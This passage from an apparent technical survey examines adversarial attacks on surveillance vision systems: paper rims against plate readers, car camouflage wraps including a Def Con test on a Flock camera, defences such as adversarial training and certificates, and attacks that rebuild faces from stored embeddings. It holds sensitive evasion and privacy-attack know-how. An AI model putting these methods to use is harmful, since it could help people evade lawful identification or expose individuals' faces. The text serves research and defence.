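Like the drop rates in re-ID tests, these losses are shares of the reads that were correct without a rim. Kalidasu and Ganapathy used this measure because the software often missed the plate even without a rim, especially from far away. In the phone tests, they used a larger version of the detector than they had used to design the rim, which made the attack somewhat harder.

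The results depended heavily on lighting. The disruption rim worked best in full sun, where it removed 60.0% of correct reads, and the impersonation rim worked best at dusk, with 17.8% success. In the dark with a camera flash, the disruption rim improved the software's performance, raising correct reads by 35% and reducing failures to find the plate by 44.3%.

The probable cause is the part of the attack that enlarges the detector's box. Number plates reflect a flash straight back to the camera, so the characters were bright and clear while the paper rim stayed dark. The software's main difficulty was finding the plate, and the rim was designed to draw the detector's box around it. Many plate readers light up the plate at night, so a driver who left this rim on after dark could be easier to track. Kalidasu and Ganapathy suggest that reflective material might fix the problem, but they tested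 neither that nor an infrared camera.

The study covered one car, one plate and one reader with known weights. The researchers chose not to test the rim on commercial systems and did not release their code. Their results show that such an attack takes few resources to build when the attacker has the reader's network, but they provide no direct evidence about Flock's cameras.

### Five cameras on one road

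A driver who passes several cameras has to avoid a correct read at every one of them. Suppose there are five, and each would normally read the plate correctly 80% of the time. The 80% is an assumption. If the rim removes 49.2% of correct reads, the chance of a correct read at each camera becomes

0.80 × (1 − 0.492) = 0.406

Each camera then fails with a probability of 0.594. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is

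0.594⁵ ≈ 0.07

Without the rim, the chance that all five cameras miss the plate would be 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. The rim makes a completely unread trip more than 200 times as likely, but at least one camera still reads the plate on 93% of trips, and the average across all trips is two cameras out of five.

The result depends heavily on the cameras' starting accuracy, which may be far below 80% in real systems. According to Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026), the city of Roseville, California, reported that its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time. At that rate, all five cameras would miss a plate without the rim on 18% of trips. If the rim worked as well on those cameras as on fast-alpr, which nobody has shown, the figure would rise to 45%.

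The cameras' readings are also probably not independent. The car passes each camera with the same rim, often within a few minutes and in similar light, and the cameras probably run the same software. Suppose each camera has a 10% chance of reading the plate on sunny trips and a 71.2% chance on all others, and that half of all trips are sunny. The average is still 40.6%, but now all five cameras fail on about 30% of trips. Nearly all of these are sunny trips, since the chance of five failures is 59% in the sun and only 0.2% otherwise.

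Differences between cameras can have the opposite effect. Kalidasu and Ganapathy found that the software's accuracy depended strongly on distance, even without a rim, and hardly at all on angle. Suppose two of the five cameras stand close to the road and read the plate 80% of the time despite the rim, while the other three read it only 14.4% of the time. The average is again 40.6%, but the chance that all five fail drops to 2.5%. The true figure for a particular road could therefore be well above or below 7%.

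The study counted a plate reading with one wrong character as a failure, but an officer could still find the car by searching for the other characters together with its make and colour.

### Camouflage for a whole car

The third kind of attack covers a vehicle's body so that the detector does not report a vehicle. Its designers mostly target self-driving cars, which must detect other vehicles, but road cameras also need a vehicle detector.

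A flat patch works from only a few directions, so researchers compute a pattern for the entire surface. RAUCA, which Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors*, developed, starts with a flat image that wraps around a three-dimensional model of the car, much as a sewing pattern fits around a body. In simplified form, the program solves

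maximise L( D( R(u, c) + b ), y )

Here *u* is the flat image, *c* is the camera's position and *R* is a renderer that draws the patterned car. The program adds a background *b* and passes the picture to the detector *D*. *L* measures how far the detector's output is from the correct answer *y*. The program can compute gradients through the renderer, so it can adjust the whole flat image at once.

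Earlier renderers drew the car without realistic light or weather, and patterns designed with them could fail in fog. Zhou and colleagues trained a second network to add these effects. They first trained it on 40,960 images from a driving simulator, which combined four sun heights, four fog densities, 20 places and 128 camera positions. A later set used more varied camera positions and gave the car a surface like a vinyl sticker instead of paint, to match the material they would use on a real object. The finished pattern beat the best earlier method by around 14% on a standard measure of detection accuracy. Zhou and colleagues report that it also beat earlier methods in real-world tests.

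These patterns are garish, but Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, tried to make camouflage that also looks natural to people. They trained an image generator to repaint the vehicle in a photograph while keeping its shape. One version copies the vehicle's immediate surroundings. The other copies something common in that type of scene, such as trees for a car park, because a moving car cannot be repainted for every new background. They first trained the generator to match the chosen style, then added a loss that penalised it for each vehicle the detector still found.

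The team measured AP50, an average precision score that counts a detected box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. On two datasets and two known detectors, the camouflage lowered AP50 from between 85.6% and 98.3% to between 11.1% and 27.5%. It also transferred to YOLOv8, an unseen detector, whose score on ordinary photographs dropped from 90.7% to about 39%.

However, the generator makes a new design for every photograph, while a driver needs one design that works from every side. The results also include aeroplanes and boats. For the physical test, Fang and colleagues projected designs onto 3D-printed models and photographed them with a phone. The detector's confidence clearly fell, but projecting onto a small model avoids most of the difficulties of wrapping a car. They acknowledge that their method does not model three-dimensional shape, materials or changes of viewpoint.

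Full-size tests are rare because wrapping a car is slow and expensive. For *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) covered a Peugeot 307 with a pattern printed on matte film and photographed it outdoors from many directions, including from a rooftop. The table shows how often three detectors missed a simulated car, a scale model and the real car, each without and with the pattern.

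| Detector | Simulation | Scale model | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.8% → 59.5% | 31.6% → 19.8% | 3.9% → 17.0% |
| YOLOv8 | 29.2% → 63.2% | 39.7% → 47.3% | 4.7% → 10.5% |
| RT-DETR | 13.1% → 63.3% | 32.8% → 62.8% | 0% → 2.5% |

The paper reports that the pattern lost about 60% of its effect between simulation and the real car, but that figure is for YOLOv5, the most favourable case. By the same calculation, the loss was 83% for YOLOv8 and 95% for RT-DETR. On YOLO11, the newest YOLO version in the study, the miss rate for the real car rose only from 4.39% without the pattern to 7.35% with it. Two other detectors missed the car less often with the pattern than without it. This may be because conditions differed between the two sets of photographs, which the team took about a week apart.

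Simulation seems to have exaggerated the threat partly because the detectors already struggled with simulated cars. Both YOLO versions missed almost 30% of them even without camouflage, compared with less than 5% for the real Peugeot.

The pattern in the Peugeot test was also not the best possible one, because the researchers had computed it for a different car and an older detector, YOLOv3. It lost detail both when they stretched it to fit the Peugeot and when they enlarged it from a version made for a 1:24 scale model. A pattern designed for the Peugeot and the detector being tested might work better.

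The wrap left the windows, wheels and headlights uncovered, and Di and colleagues think that detectors often recognised the car from these parts and its outline. Drone pictures support this. From directly above, where the patterned roof fills most of the view and the wheels are out of sight, detectors labelled the car a snowboard, a mobile phone or a bottle. But there were only 26 such pictures, and roadside cameras seldom point straight down. The pattern also appeared less effective in the evening, when YOLOv5 missed the wrapped car in only 7.6% of pictures, probably because the camera recorded less fine detail.

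### The wrapped Toyota at Def Con

In August 2026, a car wrap was reported to have defeated a Flock camera. Bill Swearingen, a security professional who runs the noRecognition project, worked with the YouTube channel Donut Media to cover a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern. They drove it past the camera at Def Con in Las Vegas. According to TechSpot, Swearingen told TechCrunch, "We proved it was effective."

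The wrap left the number plate uncovered, and the car was plainly visible in the footage. *An "invisible" car?* (Cluley, 2026) reports that the detection software nevertheless "logged nothing" and that Swearingen found the wheels a challenge. Carscoops cautioned at the time that this was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video.

The video showed weaker results. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the camera detected the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. It still detected the car with the body wrapped, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team covered the windows too, which blocked the driver's view. This fits the Peugeot results, in which uncovered parts helped detectors find the car.

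Swearingen says the camera does not save a picture if its confidence is below 75%. If so, a wrap needs to lower the confidence less against this camera than in the Peugeot test, where Di and colleagues counted detections with a confidence as low as 25%. In one of their failed attacks, the pattern lowered the confidence from 90% to 74%, which would have narrowly succeeded at a threshold of 75%. The comparison is rough, because different networks can give very different confidence scores for the same picture.

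Swearingen's broader claims rest on digital tests. He says he has run about 31 million, using a system that generates a pattern, checks it against detection software and learns from the result. He says his patterns have, between them, defeated all 11 open-source models he tried, including software used in systems associated with Flock, the body-camera maker Axon and Clearview AI. In *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (Fast Company Middle East, 2026), he called beating a single model "a solved problem for me" but said he was still looking for one pattern that worked across many.

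It is also unclear whether the 11 tests involved any vehicles. hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a second-hand summary of the project's research, lists five person detectors, four face detectors and two face recognisers. Some of these, such as YOLOv5, can also detect cars, but a pattern that hides a person from YOLOv5 will not necessarily hide a car. According to the summary, the clothing tests use a sensible control: they subtract the effect of a plain black garment covering the same area.

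The coverage of the car test describes no equivalent control. The team covered the windows with patterned film, but ordinary film would also have hidden the glass. Without a run with a plain wrap, it is impossible to tell how much of the effect came from the calculated pattern. TechSpot, Cluley and Carscoops also don't report how many times the car passed the camera, its speed and distance, or how often the camera triggered with each version of the wrap. A useful test would measure all of these by day and by night and check whether the system recorded the plate.

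The project sells clothing, though Swearingen has said vehicle skins could follow. Its crowdfunding campaign offered neck gaiters, T-shirts, sweatshirts, stickers and patches, and had raised more than $40,000 against a $5,000 goal when Fast Company Middle East reported on it. Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, warned that there is no reason to trust such products without serious testing, and that a software update could make even a tested design useless. Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns private so camera companies cannot train their software on them, which also prevents independent researchers from testing them.

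## Defences and what they cost

Adversarial training, the most widely used defence, trains a network on attacked images so that it learns to resist them. The method fits in one line:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) over every |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, *L* for its error and *y* for the correct identity. In the inner search, the program keeps the weights fixed and runs the repeated attack on a training picture, looking for the perturbation that raises the error most. In the outer update, it keeps the altered picture fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the error. It then runs the attack on the next batch with the new weights in place.

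The inner search in adversarial training finds only the worst perturbation that a few gradient steps can reach, so a stronger attack may still fool the trained network. Each step also adds to the training time, and the trained network is usually less accurate on clean images.

### Training against distance attacks

Bai and colleagues adapted the idea to re-ID in 2019. They trained an ordinary network, used it to attack every picture in its own training set, and then trained a new network on both the originals and the altered copies. The defence seemed to reduce accuracy on clean pictures only slightly. On Market-1501, mAP fell from 77.52% to 76.69% on clean pictures and rose from 0.37% to 74.14% on attacked ones.

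However, they had computed those attacked pictures on the old, undefended network. Bouniot and colleagues rebuilt the defence and attacked the new network directly, with a budget of 5/255. The table gives the mAP on Market-1501 for searches by Euclidean distance.

| Training | No attack | One guide | Self Metric | Furthest-Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.02% | 3.20% | 2.34% | 0.53% |
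| Bai and colleagues | 70.11% | 2.57% | 1.66% | 0.58% |
| Bouniot and colleagues, no guides | 68.08% | 21.67% | 25.92% | 11.77% |
| Bouniot and colleagues, with guides | 69.95% | 26.33% | 29.45% | 16.76% |

The earlier defence gave no protection against an attacker who knew the defended network. The only perturbations in its training set were made for the old weights, and the new weights had their own weaknesses.

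Bouniot and colleagues instead recompute the perturbations for every batch. This is harder for models that compare distances than for classifiers, because the stronger metric attacks need other pictures as guides, and a random batch may contain only one picture of each person. They therefore draw four more pictures of the same person from the training set and use the furthest picture in the batch as a guide to pull towards. This training lowered the network's clean mAP by about six points, and the Furthest-Negative Attack still removed three quarters of what remained.

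Limiting the size of the embedding adds little protection. Comparing embeddings by cosine similarity has the same effect as fixing their length, but undefended networks did no better with it under the three strongest attacks. The network trained with guides did slightly worse with cosine similarity, at 13.41% under the Furthest-Negative Attack. In all these tests, the attacker knew which distance the search used. The tests don't show what a cap on features deeper inside the network would do.

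### The part that re-ID throws away

The Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense, which Zhou and colleagues released in November 2025, starts from the fact that re-ID developers discard the classifier after training and keep only the encoder, which produces the embedding. They therefore also lose any resistance to attacks that depends on the classifier.

To check, the team adversarially trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, then froze the encoders and retrained only the classifiers on clean pictures. Accuracy under attack fell from 54.0% to 50.8% for one network and from 53.1% to 50.2% for the other, while clean accuracy rose slightly. About three points of robustness, a modest share, had therefore been in the classifier. CIFAR-10 is not a re-ID task, so a comparison on Market-1501 is more relevant. There, training against metric attacks instead of classification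 attacks raised mAP from 36.32% to 45.38% under the Self Metric Attack, but by only about two points under the Furthest-Negative Attack.

The remedy tries to make the encoder robust without the classifier's help. The program computes a Furthest-Negative perturbation, enlarges it by half, and blends the result with the clean picture in random proportions:

x′ = ωx + (1 − ω)[ x + 1.5(x̂ − x) ]

Here x̂ is the attacked picture and ω varies between 0.3 and 0.8, so the network receives perturbations at 30% to 105% of their original strength. The program also shifts a little of the identity label to the distant person the attack was imitating.

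Three other parts deal with generalisation. An image generator adds synthetic pictures of people who have few photos or appear mostly on one camera. A second network learns to distinguish clean embeddings from attacked ones, while the encoder learns to make them harder to distinguish. The program also makes a trial update on three quarters of each batch and checks that the update helps on the rest.

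The table gives the mAP on Market-1501 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. DAS, a 2024 method, varies the strength of the attacks during training. Zhou and colleagues took the figures for DAS, the filters and the Bouniot defence from an earlier paper.

| Defence | No attack | Furthest-Negative | Self Metric | One guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.49% | 0.20% | 0.27% | 1.25% |
| Two filters combined | 77.22% | 1.33% | 6.98% | 6.31% |
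| Bouniot and colleagues | 69.69% | 8.57% | 22.85% | 17.97% |
| DAS | 69.79% | 12.70% | 32.14% | 22.33% |
| Metric training, as run by Zhou and colleagues | 67.20% | 28.38% | 45.38% | 33.97% |
| Full Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense | 68.50% | 31.99% | 50.13% | 37.61% |

The full method does almost four times as well as the Bouniot defence under the strongest attack, mostly because the teams trained their networks differently. Like that defence, the fifth row is plain adversarial training with the Furthest-Negative Attack. It has none of the new parts, yet it accounts for more than four fifths of the improvement in every column. The new parts add three to five points. Zhou and colleagues ran each experiment three times and reported the best result.

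Training used only the Furthest-Negative Attack, so the last two columns test how well the defence generalises to other attacks. The test is easy because both attacks are closely related to the training attack and weaker than it. Printed patterns or warped shapes would be a harder test.

The loss of accuracy on clean images depends heavily on the dataset. Clean mAP fell by ten points on Market-1501 and by 13.5 on DukeMTMC-reID. On the larger MSMT17 it fell by about half, from 48.10% to 23.38%, and the Furthest-Negative Attack then reduced it to 10.58%. A defended network trained on Market-1501 and tested on DukeMTMC-reID scored 19.07% without an attack and 6.17% with one. The defence also slows training. One pass through Market-1501 took 546 seconds instead of 21, so the full 120 passes take about 18 hours instead of 41 minutes.

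The defence held up much better against transferred attacks. Perturbations computed on six other networks left the defended model's mAP on Market-1501 between 62.6% and 67.3%, close to its score on unperturbed images. But those networks were trained normally, and an attacker who expected a defence could train a defended network and compute perturbations on that instead. None of these re-ID defences was tested on vehicles.

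### What the training costs a face recogniser

*StyleAT* trains recognisers on faces that an image generator has edited, for example by making them look slightly older or turning the head. The edited faces also have faint pixel noise added. Training each network took about four days on eight graphics cards.

With the threshold set for one false match in a hundred, the RepVGG network accepted 99.1% of true pairs from LFW before this training and 99.5% after it, a difference of one pair out of 216. The paper also tested DiffPrivate, an editing attack that the training had not used. At the attack's strongest setting, the undefended network accepted 38.0% of true pairs. The defended network accepted 88.9% when the attacker computed the edits on the undefended version, but about three quarters of that improvement disappeared when the attacker had the defended version, and acceptance fell to 50.0%.

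Defending a network against one kind of change can also make it more vulnerable to another. One defence, which predates *StyleAT*, trains recognisers on faces with adversarial patches to prepare them for attacks such as patterned glasses. Under the strongest of *StyleAT*'s edits, a RepVGG trained this way accepted 34.5% of pairs showing the same person, compared with 40.5% for the undefended network.

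Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on unperturbed images far more when the match threshold is stricter. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* tested four older, adversarially trained recognisers with the threshold set for one false match in a thousand, and they accepted only 13% to 52% of true pairs from LFW. Ordinary recognisers in the same paper accepted more than 99.6% at thresholds at least as strict, though some of the gap is due to their larger training datasets.

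The four defended recognisers resisted impersonation. An attack that estimated gradients from the returned scores succeeded less than 4% of the time, and the paper's own query-based attack never succeeded. But a gate that rejects at least 48% of genuine travellers is hardly usable, and someone who wants to avoid a match would have little need to attack it.

### Cleaning the picture first

Other defences leave the recogniser unchanged and try to remove the perturbation before the image reaches it. Bit squeezing, one of the two filters in the table above, rounds each colour value to one of a small number of levels. With eight levels, the spacing is about 36 brightness steps. If an attack brightens a pixel by 8 steps, the original and brightened values usually round to the same level, which removes the change. But if the original values are evenly spread, about 22% of pixels cross a rounding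 boundary and change by about 36 steps, so the average change is still 8 steps.

This helps explain why rounding does so little against an attack that adds up thousands of small effects. The other filter, median smoothing, replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Together, the two filters lowered clean mAP by only about one point, but mAP under attack was at most 7%. Zhou and colleagues call these tests white-box without explaining how the attacks handled the filters. If the attacks ignored them, an attacker who accounted for them would do even better.

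*StyleAT* tested JPEG compression, blurring and similar filters on faces, but only against attackers who didn't know about them. The filters raised the share of same-person pairs accepted by up to 31.5 percentage points against DiffPrivate and by at most 6 against the paper's own attack. DiffPrivate seems to hide faint noise in its edits, which a filter can remove, while the paper's attack changes a person's apparent age, which no filter can undo.

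DiffPure, the best-known purifier, adds random noise to mask the perturbation, then uses an image generator to remove the noise and recover a natural-looking picture. In the same tests, it gained up to 36.6 points against DiffPrivate but lost up to 6 points against the other attack. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, reports that attackers who know about such a purifier can defeat it by computing gradients through the whole denoising process.

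Purification can also damage the picture. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) argues that adding equal noise everywhere spoils normal pixels, so it varies the amount across the picture. Its faster denoising step makes tests against informed attackers practical. It reports better results than most rival defences, though on general images rather than faces.

For faces, *Artificial Immune System of Secure Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that denoisers that protect against attacks often reduce accuracy on clean photos, because they treat all kinds of noise alike. The paper's own denoiser reduced that accuracy only slightly. The paper compares several attack methods, but such a comparison does not by itself test the defence against an attacker who knows about the denoiser.

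Kilany and Mahfouz describe purifying only the photos that a detector flags, to spare ordinary ones. *StyleAT* points out that even a perfect detector, used alone, doesn't reveal whose face is in the picture, and that rejecting every edited photo would turn away people who had used a beauty filter. Detectors also tend to do badly on images from generators they weren't trained on.

### Asking several networks

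Re-ID offers another way to detect an attack, because a search returns a list of results. *Multi-Expert Adversarial Attack Detection in Person Re-identification Using Context Inconsistency* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that sends each probe to several networks of different designs and compares the first 15 results from each. The results for a clean probe resemble the probe and one another, and largely agree across networks, while those for an attacked probe usually lack this consistency. A small classifier learns to tell clean probes from attacked ones by these patterns.

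The detector correctly classified 98.5% of Market-1501 probes under the mis-ranking attack when it used four networks, and 95.2% when it used only the attacked network. Most of the signal therefore comes from the jumbled list, and agreement between networks adds the rest. A detector trained on one of four general attacks correctly classified 93.7% to 96.9% of cases when tested on the other three.

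Unlike most of the cleaning methods, this detector was tested against attackers who knew how it worked. With full access to every network, an attack that also tried to make the results look consistent lowered detection accuracy by only 3.5 points. Another attack tried to make all the networks return the same wrong person. It succeeded for only 211 of 3,368 probes, and the detector caught 88.6% of those, missing about 24. A better-designed attack might raise that number. The tests didn't include the Furthest-Negative Attack, which pulls a probe into one distant person's cluster and might therefore produce a more orderly list of results.

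False alarms are a bigger practical problem. Half of the probes in the test were attacked, but in real use very few would be. Suppose one probe in a thousand is attacked and the detector misclassifies 1.5% of both attacked and clean probes. Among 100,000 probes, it would catch about 98 of the 100 attacked ones and raise about 1,500 false alarms, so 94% of its warnings would be wrong. The operator also has to run every search through several networks.

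### Guarantees for embeddings

All the defences above rest on tests, and a new attack may overturn them. A certificate is a proof that no change up to a certain size can alter the result at a given picture. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks built for this purpose, explains that such proofs can come from a limit on how fast the output changes:

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ K‖δ‖

If the right person's stored embedding lies at distance d₁ from the probe and the nearest wrong one at d₂, a perturbation of the probe can raise d₁ and lower d₂ by at most K‖δ‖ each. The right person therefore stays first as long as

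‖δ‖ < (d₂ − d₁) / 2K

For example, if K is 1 and the distances are 0.5 and 0.9, the guarantee covers every perturbation with a total length below 0.2. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the 37,632 inputs of a face crop, changes each input by about a quarter of one brightness step, while the attacks described here typically use five or eight steps.

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network gets right and for which the certificate covers a chosen perturbation size. True accuracy under attacks up to that size may be higher, but it can't be lower.

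A developer can also obtain a certificate for an existing network by averaging its embeddings over many noisy copies of a picture. The average changes smoothly even where the network's output doesn't. *RetrievalGuard* (2022) uses this to certify the first result of an image search. It estimates the average from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen high probability. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) proves a similar bound for embeddings of length 1 and lists computing time as an unsolved problem.

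A certificate holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence, but only for the type and size of change it covers. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* also tested Paik and colleagues' certified face recogniser. The recogniser accepted 84% of true pairs at a false match rate of one in a thousand, much better than the adversarially trained networks. But the paper's attack, which generates a new face instead of slightly altering an existing one, succeeded 76% to 91% of the time. This didn't invalidate the certificate, which doesn't cover newly generated faces.

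### Checks around the network

Experiments on attacks seldom include the safeguards around a recogniser, so the evidence on how well those safeguards work is mostly indirect. A liveness check, also called an anti-spoofing check, should stop someone who holds up a generated face on a screen. It is less suited to stopping patterned glasses or stickers, because the wearer is a live person whose face is mostly uncovered. The 3D-printed face pieces described earlier got past four commercial anti-spoofing services, which shows that such checks can fail but not how often.

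Requiring a match from several angles should make impersonation harder. Shen and colleagues' stickers never fooled ArcFace when the wearer's head was turned to one particular side, so a gate requiring a match from both sides would have rejected every attempt. Against CosFace and FaceNet, at most about 17% of attempts could have passed. However, the stickers were not designed to beat such a rule. Genuine users would also have to match twice.

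Defending against evasion requires the opposite rule, which accepts a match from one good frame. ArcFace still correctly matched people wearing the printed forehead patch in 28% to 37% of frames, so a camera that films them for a minute has many chances to identify them. Extra cameras also add chances. In the number-plate example, the rim would defeat all five cameras on only 7% of trips if their errors were independent. However, more comparisons also produce more false matches. At a rate of one false match per million comparisons, checking 100 frames could raise the risk to one in 10,000 for each stored face.

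Human review works better against false matches than missed ones. An operator can notice that a search for a woman has returned a man, even if the perturbations are impossible to detect, as Bouniot and colleagues describe theirs. After an evasion attack, however, the right picture may be thousands of places down the list, where nobody will look.

Reviewers also make mistakes when the wrong person looks similar, and a search of a large gallery tends to find such people. In all nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, police officers made the final decision. Some attacks mislead people directly. At *StyleAT*'s strongest settings, people were also substantially less accurate at confirming who was in the picture.

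## Recovering private information from recognition models

A recogniser can resist every attack described so far and still expose the people whose pictures it stores or learned from. An attacker who obtains a gallery may be able to recover the faces in it, even if the operator has disguised the pictures or kept only their embeddings. It may also be possible to work out whose pictures the developers trained the network on by querying it.

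### A gallery that only the network can read

An organisation that runs its searches on a rented cloud server must store its gallery there, where an administrator or a hacker could view it. Homomorphic encryption would let the server compute on encrypted pictures, but it is too slow for large networks. In 2023, Su and colleagues proposed adversarial visual information hiding, which perturbs the pictures instead. Unlike an ordinary attack, the perturbation makes a picture look like noise while preserving its embedding.

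A face crop has 37,632 input values, but its embedding may have only 512, so a vast number of images produce almost the same embedding. Nearly all of these images are meaningless to a person.

*Unveiling Hidden Visual Information* sets out the method. Starting from an original picture *x*, a program looks for a hidden picture *x′* that minimises

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ − λ₁‖x − x′‖ + λ₂V(x′) + λ₃‖x − k(x′)‖

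The first term preserves the embedding, and the second pushes the pixels away from the original. *V* adds up the colour values in small overlapping patches and measures how much the totals vary, so lowering it evens out the light and dark areas that would show the outline of a face. In the last term, *k* is the key model, a network held only by the gallery's owner that turns the hidden picture back into the original.

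On LFW, the network that did the searching accepted 98.4% of true pairs with both the hidden gallery and the original pictures. A different network accepted only 14.9% with the hidden gallery. A hidden gallery therefore works with one recogniser, and an owner who upgrades the recogniser has to hide every picture again.

### Rebuilding the hidden pictures

Each key model is a full neural network, so a separate one for every picture would need a lot of storage. Pictures that share a key also share one unknown rule for turning noise back into a photo, and *Unveiling Hidden Visual Information* presents an attack designed to learn that rule. The attacker, who might be a curious server administrator, has the hidden gallery, the recogniser's weights and a collection of ordinary pictures of the same kind, but not the key model or any of the originals.

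The attack trains a replacement key model *a* by minimising the average of

‖f(T(a(x′))) − f(x′)‖

The hidden picture still has the original's embedding, so the attacker can check whether a rebuilt picture has it too. Many meaningless pictures would also pass this check, so the attack first applies a transformation, *T*, that randomly flips, pads and crops the rebuilt picture. A second network compares small patches of the rebuilt picture with ordinary pictures and penalises patches that look unnatural. On the face dataset AgeDB-30, with 1% of the gallery sharing a key, these two additions raised the share of true pairs that a recogniser accepted from 32.9% to 62.8%.

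The face columns in the table show the share of true pairs that a separate, larger recogniser accepted at a false match rate of 1%. The person and vehicle columns show rank-1 accuracy.

| Gallery pictures | Faces (LFW) | Faces (CFP-FP) | People (Market-1501) | Vehicles (VeRi-776) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 99.8% | 97.1% | 91.2% | 90.0% |
| Hidden | 14.9% | 57.9% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Restored with the real key | 99.8% | 96.4% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
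| Rebuilt, 1% share a key | 61.2% | 55.4% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Rebuilt, 3% share a key | 82.5% | 63.0% | 14.7% | 5.2% |
| Rebuilt, 10% share a key | 73.7% | 66.3% | 42.9% | 19.5% |
| Rebuilt, 70% share a key | 97.0% | 81.7% | 77.2% | 52.0% |

The paper concludes that the attack succeeds once 1% of a gallery shares a key. The LFW column gives some support for this, although the paper describes faces rebuilt at 1% as blurred and hard to recognise. On CFP-FP, random faces scored 59.0%, so the attack did no better than chance at 1%. For people and vehicles, the rebuilt pictures at 1% were hardly more useful than the hidden ones. The results at 70% are much stronger evidence that sharing a key widely is unsafe. (The dip at 10% on LFW comes from runs that varied enormously, with a standard deviation of 34 points.)

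Vehicle images resisted the attack best, partly because the hiding process damages them. Even the real key restored rank-1 accuracy to only 70.7%, and the attack reached about three quarters of that. These tests measured whether a network could match the rebuilt cars, not whether a person could read a plate or see the driver.

### From an embedding back to a face

Many face systems store embeddings instead of photos, partly because privacy rules in the European Union and China discourage keeping raw images. However, an attacker can still reconstruct a face from a leaked embedding. The attacker submits a large number of public photos to the recogniser, records the embedding of each, trains a second network to reconstruct the photos from their embeddings, and then applies that network to the leaked embedding. The attack by Kim and colleagues had to estimate the victim's embedding from scores,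 whereas this one uses the actual embedding.

*LBFTI* (Shen, Gan and Xia, 2026) uses separate networks to generate the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and skin from a face embedding. Another network assembles these parts and adds the hair and background. This network also receives the embedding, because the separate parts lose some of the information that identifies the person.

The rebuilt faces were tested in two ways. Comparing a rebuilt face with the photo that produced the leaked embedding shows whether an attacker could get into the system that leaked the embedding. Comparing it with other photos of the same person is closer to testing an attack on a different system, where the victim enrolled with another photo.

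ArcFace matched 99.9% of the LFW faces rebuilt from its embeddings to the original photo, at a threshold that allows one false match in a thousand. It matched 95.1% to other photos of the same person, compared with 69.8% for the best earlier method. Without the second use of the embedding, the 95.1% fell to 14.4%. ElasticFace, a recogniser not used in training, matched 94.1% to other photos.

The results were much weaker on AgeDB, which has photos of each person at widely different ages. ArcFace accepted only 33.0% of the rebuilt faces as a match for other photos of the same person. The published tables don't show how often it accepts two real photos of the same person in AgeDB, so some of the drop may come from the recogniser and not from the rebuilt faces. When the leaked embeddings came from ElasticFace, the acceptance rate was 13.5%, no better than with earlier methods.

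The test favours the attacker in two ways. Its threshold of one in a thousand is far looser than a border gate's, and the training minimises the difference between the embeddings of the real and rebuilt faces. Minimising that difference normally requires gradients through the recogniser, which the paper assumes the attacker cannot obtain. In a survey, 85% of participants found LBFTI's faces more similar to the originals than those of competing methods, but this comparison doesn't show that a guard would accept LBFTI's faces.

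Another approach needs less training because it reuses an existing face generator. In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, Han, Li and Denzler (2026) use IPA-FaceID, which generates portraits from the embeddings of its own recogniser. They train only a small network that converts a leaked embedding into the kind IPA-FaceID expects. Producing a face then takes 2.6 seconds. Four other recognisers, set to a 1% false match rate, accepted an average of 83.7% of the faces rebuilt from one ordinary network's embeddings, compared with 7.5% without the conversion step.

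Han and colleagues also attacked four recognisers designed to protect privacy, and the rebuilt faces passed between 67.6% and 84.4% of the time. These systems disguise the picture before it enters the network but leave the embedding unprotected. Splitting an embedding across several servers protects it better, but 32.5% of faces rebuilt from less than 30% of an embedding's numbers still passed ArcFace, compared with 76.1% for a complete embedding.

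Other methods scramble the embedding before storing it. For one of the privacy-focused recognisers, PolyProtect lowered the average acceptance rate from 83.1% to 19.6%, and SlerpFace lowered it to 28.0%. MLP-Hash lowered it only to 66.2%, but the researchers used the same secret setting for everyone, while MLP-Hash was designed to use a different one for each user. Cloaking the photos with Fawkes before computing the embeddings also gave partial protection, with an average of 47.8%.

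### Finding out who was in the training data

A membership inference attack tests whether a particular picture was in a network's training data. Re-ID datasets split training and test data by person, so determining whether one picture was used for training also reveals whether the person in it was part of the training set.

Attacks on classifiers exploit a network's usually higher confidence about pictures it has already seen. A re-ID network gives the attacker only embeddings, but Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found in *Re-ID-leak* that the distances between embeddings also reveal whether a picture was used in training. Training separates different people most thoroughly in the pictures the network has seen, so a training picture is usually further from a random set of other people's pictures than a new one is. Across three networks and three datasets, the average gap was between 5% and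 15%.

A single distance says almost nothing, because distances vary so much from pair to pair. The attack therefore measures the distance from the picture *x* to many reference pictures r₁ to r_N:

v = ( ‖f(x) − f(r₁)‖², …, ‖f(x) − f(r_N)‖² )

A small network then looks at the whole list and decides whether *x* was in the training data.

When the attacker knew the re-ID network and already had 4,000 pictures labelled as used or unused, the attack was right 81% to 92% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A similar attack that used each embedding alone, without any distances, was right 73% to 81% of the time.

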